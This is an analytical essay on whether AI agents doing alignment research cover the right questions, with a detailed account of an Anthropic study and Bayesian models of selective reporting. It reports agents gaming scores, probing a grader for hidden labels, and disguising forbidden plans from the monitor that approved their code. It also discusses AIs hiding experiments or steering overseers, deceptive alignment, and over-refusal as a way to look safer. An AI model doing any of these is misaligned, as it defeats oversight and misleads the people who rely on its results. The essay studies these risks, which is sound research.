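# Why checking every result does not show that AI alignment research covers the right questions

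## What does checking each result show, and what does it leave open?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train models, test them for deception and other faults, try remedies and inspect the network's internals. Now that AI systems can write code and run experiments, developers have begun to give them some of this work. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments.

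In 2023, OpenAI formed a team to solve alignment within four years for AIs far more capable than people, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and have it solve the rest of the problem. Working versions of such a researcher now exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic set nine copies of the company's Claude model to work on one open problem, and the agents' methods beat those that the human researchers had tuned. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that human researchers are slow and scarce, so safety work that waits for them may come too late if AI speeds up the building of more powerful AI.

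Carlsmith distinguishes two grounds for trusting a piece of work. A reader of a physics textbook can work through the claims, or can rely on the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. The second ground is weak when the author is an AI, because nobody yet has a dependable way to tell what an advanced AI is aiming at. This motivates the proposal to rely on the work alone and check every result. The purest version is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which relies on the fact that a machine can check a mathematical proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues more broadly in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluating research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it.

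### What the checks establish

Verification means checking one result, by proof checking, rerunning, testing on withheld data or expert review. These differ a good deal in strength.

Proof checking comes closest to requiring no trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote all the proofs and code, and the design assumes that any of them may cheat. Security engineers often use a program called a solver to determine whether any attack on a system is possible. Anyone can try an attack that the solver finds, but a report that no attack exists gives them nothing to try, and Philipp found four solvers that sometimes report this wrongly. So the solver must also supply a certificate, a list of small steps ending in a contradiction. For example, take four conditions on two yes-or-no facts: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", "not x or not y". The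 first two force x to be true and the last two force it to be false, so nothing can satisfy all four. Each step of a certificate lists the earlier lines it depends on, so the checker never has to search. This keeps the checker small enough for engineers to prove it correct.

Checking a proof leaves open whether the formal statement means what people wanted it to mean. Philipp has a human review each specification and then locks it so that the agents can't change it, but concedes that a wrong specification can be locked in too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 published papers by hand into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and reviewed each translation. An AI audit still found mistakes in 11 of the 50. A proof of any of those 11 could have passed the checker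 while establishing something other than the theorem in the paper.

Rerunning the code shows that the reported procedure yields the reported number. A correct number can still come from a wrong mechanism, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems. Rerunning also requires materials that are often missing. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

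Testing on withheld data guards against methods that work only on the examples their author has seen. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents had to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on the true labels. The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspace and had a remote service do the scoring. Some agents still found a true label by changing their answer on a single test item and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen this and now recommend also testing methods on entirely new datasets. When they tested two of the agents' ideas this way, both worked on mathematics problems, but one failed on code.

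Such tests need something to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only faults that have public benchmarks, such as deception and flattery, and sets aside problems like finding out what a model knows but does not say. For those problems, the remaining check is expert review, which depends on trust more than it may seem to. In Carlsmith's example, a manager who reads an employee's code may catch every innocent bug but miss the ones the employee deliberately hid. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. And if developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will be the kind that reviewers overlook. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *a minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 proposal, concluded from this that evaluation is not easier than production.

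That claim seems too strong in general. It applies to expert review, less to withheld tests, and hardly at all to proof checking, where an agent trained to please the checker still has to produce a valid proof. Even the weaker checks rule out some errors with modest effort. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. A developer that does not trust its AI researcher has even more reason to run these checks.

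### From true results to coverage

Suppose, then, that the checks work perfectly and every reported result is true. There is an objection that survives even this.

People want alignment research to inform decisions, above all whether to deploy a new model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call the judgement behind that decision an overall safety assessment. In their version, it is an estimate, based on many studies, of the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective. Such an assessment needs both true results and coverage, the extent to which a body of research addresses the questions on which the decision depends.

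Let R be the set of reported results and Q the set of questions that bear on the decision. Verification, carried through completely, establishes this:

*for every result r in R, r is true.*

Full coverage requires this:

*for every question q in Q, R contains a result that answers q.*

The first statement is about results and the second is about questions, and the first does not limit what Q contains. A programme that reports one true but trivial result satisfies the first statement. If a question in Q has no answer in R, adding true results about other questions does not answer it. So no number of passed checks guarantees that the research covers the questions in Q. Ding and colleagues make a related point about AI research systems when they write that verification "attaches only to its individual outputs".

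In principle, someone could treat "these results cover the question" as one more result and check it, but the checker would need Q and would need to know that Q is complete. Bowkis and colleagues classify judging whether a body of research is broad enough as a task that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

Formal proof partly solves this problem, because one theorem can cover infinitely many cases. A proof that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials holds even for attacks that no one has thought of, at least within the formal model of the system. If a decision depends on a single property that people can write down, one verified result may be enough. For anything larger, the specification can omit an important property, just as a list of experiments can omit an important experiment. Tegmark and Omohundro in effect accept this,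 since they want people to keep the job of writing specifications, with AI help to make sure that no desirable property is missing.

A body of true results can fall short of coverage in three ways.

Someone may have found a result and not reported it. For example, an agent might test a new lie detector on several models and find that it works on the older ones but fails on the newest. If the write-up reports only the results for the older models, anyone who repeats those experiments will get the same figures.

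A result may also be missing because nobody asked the question. For example, every study of a model's honesty might examine its answers to people in a chat window, and none might look at the messages it sends to other AI agents. A complete log of every experiment would not help, because there is no hidden result to uncover. The essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that when a client hires an expert to think for them, the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck. A client who does not know that a question exists will not notice that its answer is missing.

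The research may also answer questions that do not matter to the decision. For example, a long series of careful experiments might settle which wording of a safety instruction works best on a small model that no one intends to use. Even if every result is true and fully reported, the work uses up effort and adds to the volume of evidence, which is easy to mistake for coverage when agents can produce hundreds of papers.

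Each of these gaps can have any of three causes. One is deceit, where an AI with its own aims leaves out the experiment that would expose it, steers its overseers away from a line of inquiry, or overloads them with irrelevant work. Another is incentive, where someone benefits from the omission without needing to intend to mislead anyone. An agent scored on successful methods has no reason to dwell on the failures, and a company has little reason to fund a study that could only delay its product. The last is habit. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions drifted towards the same few ideas, though nothing in the setup rewarded them for agreeing with one another. They also note that human researchers typically publish only their successes, which is probably due to both incentive and habit.

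The objection therefore does not depend on models being deceptive. Much work on AI safety aims to detect models that secretly work against their developers, but success there would remove only one cause of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and still conclude that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment.

### Human science has the same gaps

One could reply that all this is equally true of research by people. Nobody has certified that physics or medicine asked all the right questions. In both fields, failed studies go unreported and plenty of published work matters to no one. Both have still made enormous progress, so it may seem unfair to hold AI researchers to a standard that no human field has met.

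The reply rules out the conclusion that research without guaranteed coverage is worthless. How far it applies to alignment research depends on why human science succeeds. Carlsmith credits constant experiment and the formal methods of mathematics, and notes that fields with less of either, such as economics, struggle more. Bowkis and colleagues credit repetition over time. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Their judgement was poor, but later work corrected the error.

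Later work also fills gaps in coverage. For example, doctors start looking for a side effect after a drug harms patients in a way the trials did not check for, and engineers add wind to their calculations after a bridge sways in it. In cases like these, people discover the question they missed only after a failure. They can correct the gap this way only if the failure is visible and survivable and they have time to act before the next one.

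Alignment may not offer those conditions. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a drug on a patient is direct but could kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what the drug does in the body. The direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is aligned is to release it, and if it fails that test, no one can adjust the training afterwards. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with research on making AI more capable, where a team whose training run fails loses money and tries again. Time may also be short. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to fall within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, although the paper disputes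 the reasoning behind that forecast.

Leike disagrees that alignment must be right the first time. Developers release models in small steps, and Leike argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that they can improve their safeguards with each release. This is plausible for many faults. If a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tests, people notice, the damage is limited, and the next version can be better. Researchers learned this way from the label-stealing agents at Anthropic, a failure they had not imagined. The argument is weaker for a fault that appears only once a model is capable enough to hide it or do serious harm, because earlier models would have given no warning.

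Eighteen years passed between the 1887 experiment that counted most heavily against the aether and the 1905 theory that let physicists do without it. AI agents could no doubt do the experiments and theorising much faster. But a fault that shows only in use emerges only as fast as people use the system, so adding more agents to the research does little to reveal it sooner.

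## Who chooses the questions when AI does alignment research?

If developers cannot wait for every fault to appear in use, someone has to decide beforehand which faults to look for. So far, people have mostly made that choice. An August 2026 study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, illustrates how much they decide, because AI agents did nearly everything else in it.

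### Ten faults and a score

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to find ways to train one particular fault out of a small language model. The researchers chose ten faults that others had already studied widely and that a deployed model could plausibly show. For each fault they collected three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. They withheld one more benchmark from the agents to see whether a method worked beyond the tests it was tuned on.

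| Fault | What the model does | What was new in the withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes otherwise | New questions, with a user who pushes back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Another family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | The model works as an agent that uses tools |
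| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
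| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in a text adventure |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

People made many smaller choices too. They picked target models with room to improve. They dropped any pairing of model and fault where the model scored above 0.9 or below 0.05 on a benchmark, or where the benchmark had fewer than 25 cases to score. They also read about 25 test items and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check whether the labels were right and whether the test provoked the fault.

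They also defined success. On each benchmark, a method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes:

*closed share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. An ordinary average would give 0.57. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent cannot win by doing well only on the easy ones.

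Five agents then worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey written by four other agents. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour and shared the score with the other four agents working on that fault.

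### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the withheld benchmark. The researchers then used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The retrained models did better in almost every audit, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

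For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and could not test their ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first averages the winners of several long searches and the second averages six people's untested proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Each winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates its score somewhat. The researchers acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

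A monitoring model reviewed the records of 1,601 attempts and found that agents had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise the score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. One resubmission reached the top three for its fault by chance, but none of the 39 attempts is among the methods the study reports. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

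In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the measure covers only ten faults, so it can't show whether Sonnet's roughly 2,400 training examples would achieve everything else that Anthropic's own training does.

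### What the agents had no way to notice

The researchers deliberately used the withheld benchmarks to test new cases of the same fault. For example, they distinguish between lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie. If agents had trained against one, the researchers did not test on the other. This is a fair way to find out whether a method works, but it gives no information about forms of deception that nobody put on the list. The audits had the same limit, because their instructions named the behaviour to provoke.

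Even for a single fault, the results depended heavily on which tests people picked. The researchers had one team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). When they repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams and a different benchmark for each, almost nothing carried over to the benchmarks a team had not seen. The researchers say it is hard to predict how well a choice of benchmark will work out, and they recommend using as many as possible.

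Side effects raise the same difficulty. In two week-long runs on larger models, agents tried to reduce ten safety problems at once. The researchers had anticipated that a model could look safer on all ten by refusing more requests, so they set a limit on refusing harmless ones. In one run, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but broke this limit, and the best submission that met every condition reached 21.6. Without the limit, the top submission would have been a model that refused too many ordinary requests.

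The researchers list a related worry first among the ways such work could fail. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor to address in weaker models, though they could become dangerous in a stronger one. Agents then "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning they have no score to improve. The researchers suggest tools that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a test, which would help once somebody has noticed the fault. They also suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones. This could help sooner, but the model would learn from faults that people had already recorded, so it would have no examples of a type that had escaped notice in every earlier generation.

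The agents did not search widely for methods, let alone for new questions. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on work from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Starting five agents from five different human ideas broadened the search at first, but the effect disappeared within about 20 methods. The narrow search did not visibly hurt the scores, so a high score is not evidence of a wide search. On two faults, the agents did switch techniques when another did better. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audits and worse in the sycophancy audits.

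### Does it help that people choose the targets?

The researchers propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. They consider this comparatively safe because a test fixed in advance determines whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research in which flawed human judgement lets an agent's errors through. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the point more strongly: "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides".

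This seems right as a point about methods. An agent cannot raise its benchmark score through persuasion, and the checks against cheating worked well. Because humans control the list of questions, an agent with aims of its own also cannot hide a fault by quietly dropping the question that would expose it.

But fallible humans chose the benchmarks, deciding which ten faults to include and how much lost ability to tolerate. Their check on general abilities, for instance, would miss most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points, and the measured ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults. Under this division of labour, humans make their judgements at the start of the research, and nothing the agents do afterwards tests those judgements. Anthropic acknowledges this in a section of its summary headed "Are we measuring the right things?", which mentions political bias as one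 thing the study left out.

When people choose the questions, the research covers the right ones only if they choose every question that bears on the decision. The agents' success in answering the chosen questions is not evidence that none were left out. So having people choose the questions protects against some causes of a gap, but it does not show that there is no gap.

Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea for fixing the fault did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own method. People had already chosen the fault and the benchmarks in both groups, so the result is little evidence about who should make those choices.

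### How long will people go on choosing?

Anthropic's arrangement resembles what Bowkis and colleagues describe as an early stage of automation. Agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models. People set the targets and directions and put together the overall safety assessment. Even at this stage, agents make some of the choices. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to set up and how to interpret the response. Those decisions affect whether people learn what they wanted to know from the experiment.

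At a later stage, agents propose the research directions, invent the metrics and increasingly write the safety assessment. People evaluate the work and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. Bowkis and colleagues are particularly concerned about the metrics. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, people invented the score that the agents tried to raise. If an agent invents such a score and nobody spots a flaw in it, every later study that optimises for the score inherits the flaw, and many results can be wrong for the same reason.

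Steering research means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. At the later stage, people would still do the steering, but they would do less of the research themselves, which would probably make them worse at steering.

Two studies by other groups, both from October 2026, give some idea of how close that stage is. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build benchmarks for AI research agents. When the agent chose its own subject, it made a benchmark that was far too easy. Claude Opus 5, which didn't help build it, scored 98 out of 100. For another benchmark, the researchers told the agent in one sentence to test whether AI systems can judge a paper's reply to its reviewers, and Opus 5 scored 83.1. When given detailed instructions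 and a selection of sources, the agent made a version of this benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 65.9.

The unaided result comes from a single run on a different subject, so the comparison is rough. The comparison is also mainly about difficulty, and a difficult test can still measure something unimportant. But unlike the Anthropic comparison, it provides evidence about choosing targets, and it found that detailed human direction helped a good deal. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models become more powerful.

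In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose their own questions within a broad area. Five consecutive runs each produced a finished paper without human advice on the research, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near academic workshop level.

While developing this system, Fujimura kept revising the one or two sentences that set the research area, and the agents' questions changed with them. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed mostly questions about language models and research practice. When a later version dropped the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, 14 of another model's 15 questions were about such problems. In one run, 7 of 15 questions concerned matters such as storage and caching, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own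 computing resources. Other things also changed between runs, so these were not controlled comparisons. The results still suggest that a person can influence an agent's choice of questions without realising it, through a sentence written for another purpose.

Agents can already choose research questions, though not always good ones. How long people keep choosing them will depend partly on whether developers are willing to wait for people to do it. AI may take over some of this work fairly soon. Anthropic plans to make Claude better at measuring subtle faults, and the forecaster that Chen and colleagues suggest would recommend to people which possible faults to test for first.

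### The pull of what agents can score

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they can check whether a number improves, such as how many errors a model makes on a fixed test. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes most of biology and physics, researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can run more experiments when they disagree. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Philosophy is the standard example, and people have a much weaker record of settling disputes there. Alignment includes all three kinds of research. Anthropic's agents did the first kind, while deciding which faults might matter in a future model is largely conceptual.

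This difference could shift effort towards measurable problems without anyone deciding that it should. A team of agents can try 150 ways of reducing sycophancy in two days and rank them by score, but it has no comparable way to rank accounts of how a future model might deceive its developers. A laboratory that gives more computing time and staff to whatever is making visible progress will therefore tend to favour work on sycophancy. Among measurable faults, it will also tend to favour those that can be tested quickly. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents would get far fewer attempts at those.

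Their own study had to select problems this way because it needed faults with good benchmarks that had enough cases to give a stable score. These requirements were sensible for one experiment. But if most laboratories choose problems by the same rules, problems that don't meet those rules will get little of the new labour.

Much of the extra effort on measurable faults might also achieve little. The researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The audits covered only a handful of methods on two faults, and the researchers leave open whether the gains level off. If they do, agents could keep raising benchmark scores long after the model had stopped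 getting much safer.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about where this leads. Agents that are good at experiments could test ways of supervising AI on questions that people judge poorly, and could study how models work internally. Both would make it easier to trust an AI with conceptual work later. Some conceptual questions have also become testable as models improved. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect other aims, was once mostly theoretical, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it. On this view, it is reasonable to start with measurable problems.

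That depends on someone reserving people and computing time for the other questions while the measurable ones are producing results quickly. None of these studies tracks how laboratories divide their effort, so the drift remains a prediction. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be enough to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, but expects safe superintelligence to need conceptual advances that nobody can test beforehand. If that is right, a programme could neglect conceptual questions for years and still report good results, because the neglect would only matter near the end.

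## How can true results add up to a false conclusion?

Readers may not notice that research has left a question out, and the results they do have can lead them to a confident but wrong answer to it, even when every result is true and they reason carefully. The gap would do limited harm if readers always treated the missing question as open.

The usual way to show this is with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. O'Connor and Weatherall (2019), in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science*, describe a degree of belief as a credence, a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a model is safe thinks it has a 75% chance of being safe, or odds of 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a safe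 model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a test, a pass raises even odds that the model is safe to 3 to 1.

### Leaving out the failures

Suppose a safe model passes each test in a series with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one passes with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that for a given model one result does not change the chances of the next. A developer reports three passes. Each is three times likelier from a safe model, so together they favour "safe" by

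*3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1.*

A reader who began with even odds should now be 96% confident that the model is safe.

But suppose the developer ran ten tests and the model failed the other seven. A safe model fails with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.7, so each failure is seven times likelier from an unsafe model. For the full record, the odds that the model is safe are

*27 ÷ 7⁷ = 27 ÷ 823,543, or about 1 to 30,000.*

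The reader went wrong by treating the three passes as the only tests. Someone who knows how the developer chose what to report can correct for this. If the developer ran ten tests and reports every pass, the reader can infer the seven failures and reach the same odds as someone with the full record. Suppose instead the reader knows only that the developer keeps testing until it has three passes, and gives up after ten tests. A safe model almost always gets its three passes, but an unsafe one gets them 62% of the time, so the report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.6. If the developer never gave up, every model would eventually get three passes and the report would be no evidence of safety.

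Readers sometimes learn part of the rule that decided which evidence was left out. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and described what it had to leave out. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. If that was the only reason, the missing evidence could point either way, so readers should be less certain but have no obvious reason to move their estimate up or down. They would have such a reason if a company removed evidence because it looked bad.

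A veto over a whole document is harder for readers to allow for. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It let the review appear and redacted nothing, as the review discloses. If Anthropic had used its veto, there would have been no published review to disclose it.

### Passing on true findings selectively

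A person can mislead others in this way without controlling the research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In one version, policymakers can become almost certain of something false even though every scientist shares honest results.

The scientists in the model compare two options, such as two medical treatments. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing new. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues,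 and everyone updates by Bayes' rule on the results they see.

Policymakers start out sceptical of B and run no trials themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results but passes on only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

Small studies often mislead by chance, so the propagandist has plenty of real misleading results to use and does not have to invent any. Some of the simulations used 20 scientists, ten trials per study and a 55% success rate for B. With those numbers, B succeeds in fewer than five of the ten trials in about 26% of studies.

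Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22, and each failure divides them by 1.22. An average study has one more success than failure, so it multiplies the odds by 1.22. The studies that the propagandist picks have about three more failures than successes, and each divides the odds by about 1.8. If all 20 scientists are trying B, they produce about five such studies a round. In a typical round, a policymaker who listens to ten scientists updates as follows:

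| Source | Effect on the odds that B is better |
|---|---|
| Everything from ten scientists | Multiplies them by about 7 |
| The propagandist's selection | Divides them by about 24 |
| Both together | Divides them by about 3 |

After several rounds, this policymaker is nearly certain that A is better. A policymaker who listens to all 20 scientists multiplies the odds by about 55 and divides them by 24, and so gradually reaches the truth. If the policymaker listened to about 16 scientists, the two effects would cancel out.

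In simulations with these settings, policymakers became convinced that A was better while the scientists correctly settled on B. The effect was weaker when policymakers listened to more scientists. Policymakers in this version counted a study twice if they heard about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

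Larger studies and a bigger difference between A and B also protected policymakers, because both generally leave the propagandist with fewer misleading results to pass on. Adding scientists often did not help. If policymakers keep listening to the same number of scientists, the newcomers mainly give the propagandist more results to choose from. This may matter for automated research, because AI agents can run experiments much faster than people can read the results.

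The propagandist can also run its own studies, using the same methods as everyone else, and publish only those that favour A. This works best when the studies are small. If the propagandist can afford 1,000 trials of B, one large study would almost certainly show that B is better. A thousand studies of one trial each would produce about 450 failures, and someone who saw only those would think B never worked. Additional independent scientists do help against this strategy, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool small studies before publishing.

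Selective reporting can slow learning even when nobody intends to mislead. In another version, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The results favouring B are a little stronger on average, so policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly. With ten trials per study and a 55% success rate, a "balanced" pair of studies shifts the odds about a quarter as far as a random pair. An AI agent that summarises other agents' experiments for a manager would be in much the same position as the journalist.

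The policymakers whom Weatherall and colleagues describe as updating rationally do so only in a narrow sense, because they apply Bayes' rule to each study as though it had reached them by chance. A policymaker who knew how many studies there were, and that the propagandist shares every bad result, could work out roughly how many good results were missing. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for selection in a similar way, but they leave the details to later work. They also warn that some adjustments that seem sensible backfire. In a model that O'Connor and Weatherall describe, scientists give less weight to evidence from people they disagree with, and the community can split permanently into two camps, one of them wrong.

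The simulations show that selective sharing can mislead people under these conditions, but they can't show how much it delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical work for that. The averages also exclude runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, though these runs never made up more than about 10% of the data.

### Finding another real cause

The propagandist in that model needs studies whose results are misleading by chance, but an accurate study of a different subject can also lead people away from the truth. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses cases such as Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise. Much of that research was sound, but it shifted blame for obesity away from sugary drinks.

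In their model, a harm has two possible causes, an industrial product and something else. Suppose that each is at work in half of all cases, independently of the other. That gives four equally common kinds of case. Their probabilities imply that the harm occurs this often in 100 cases of each kind:

| | Other cause absent | Other cause at work |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial cause absent | 10 | 80 |
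| Industrial cause at work | 80 | 90 |

The harm occurs in 260 of the 400 cases, and the industrial cause is at work in 170 of those. So someone who knows only that the harm has occurred should have a credence of 170 ÷ 260, or 0.65, that the industrial cause is at work. If good research then shows that the other cause is at work, only the 170 harmful cases in the right-hand column remain. The industrial cause is at work in 90 of them, so the credence falls to 90 ÷ 170, or 0.53. The other cause accounts for some of the harm, so there is less reason to suspect the product. Statisticians call this explaining away.

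On that evidence, 0.53 is the right credence. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that the audience is still misled, even though it knows more than before, because it hears too much about one cause and too little about the other. They add that the sponsor picks its topic to create this imbalance. If the product really is a cause, an equally good study of it would have moved the credence towards 1, but nobody paid for that study, or nobody publicised it.

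Knowing the sponsor's motive helps little, because it gives no reason to doubt the study of the other cause and does not show what a study of the product would have found. But if the sponsor has probably studied its own product and would have published a favorable result, the lack of a published result is evidence against the product.

The same thing could happen in alignment research without a sponsor. Suppose a model deletes a user's files during a test. The instructions may have been ambiguous, or training may have left the model careless about damage. Agents can easily rerun the test with a thousand wordings, and may find that ambiguity does contribute. People should then be somewhat less confident that training is to blame. If nobody has a comparable test for the effects of training, that confidence may stay low whether or not training was at fault. O'Connor and Freeborn note that this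 kind of distraction can be accidental, because scientists' values and journalists' incentives also affect which causes people hear about.

How far the credence falls depends on the numbers in the table, and it may not fall at all. If the harm occurred in 10, 30, 30 and 90 cases, each cause would triple the risk whether or not the other was present, and the credence would be 0.75 both before and after the research. The calculation also assumes no other causes and that the two causes do not tend to occur together.

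A true finding can change a decision without changing any belief about the main question. In one of O'Connor and Freeborn's examples, wind power has an 80% chance of reducing the effects of global warming, which counts as +1, and a 50% chance of harming birds, which counts as −1. Its expected value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If new research raises the chance of harm to birds to 90%, the value falls to −0.1 and wind power looks like a mistake. The calculation leaves out the effects of fossil fuels on birds, which O'Connor and Freeborn describe as much more serious.

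### Counting one assumption many times

Complete and balanced reporting would prevent most of these errors, but a reader who has every study can still be overconfident. In 1954, as O'Connor and Weatherall recount, the gastroenterologist E.D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. For the next 30 years, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although the idea was right and stomachs do contain bacteria. Whatever prevented Palmer from detecting them in one patient probably did so in the others too, so his thousand results were much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

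Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty when people combine many alignment studies into an overall safety assessment. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is safe. Each paper might be accurate about its own experiment. But if the interpretations of all ten results depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, the whole case for safety could fail.

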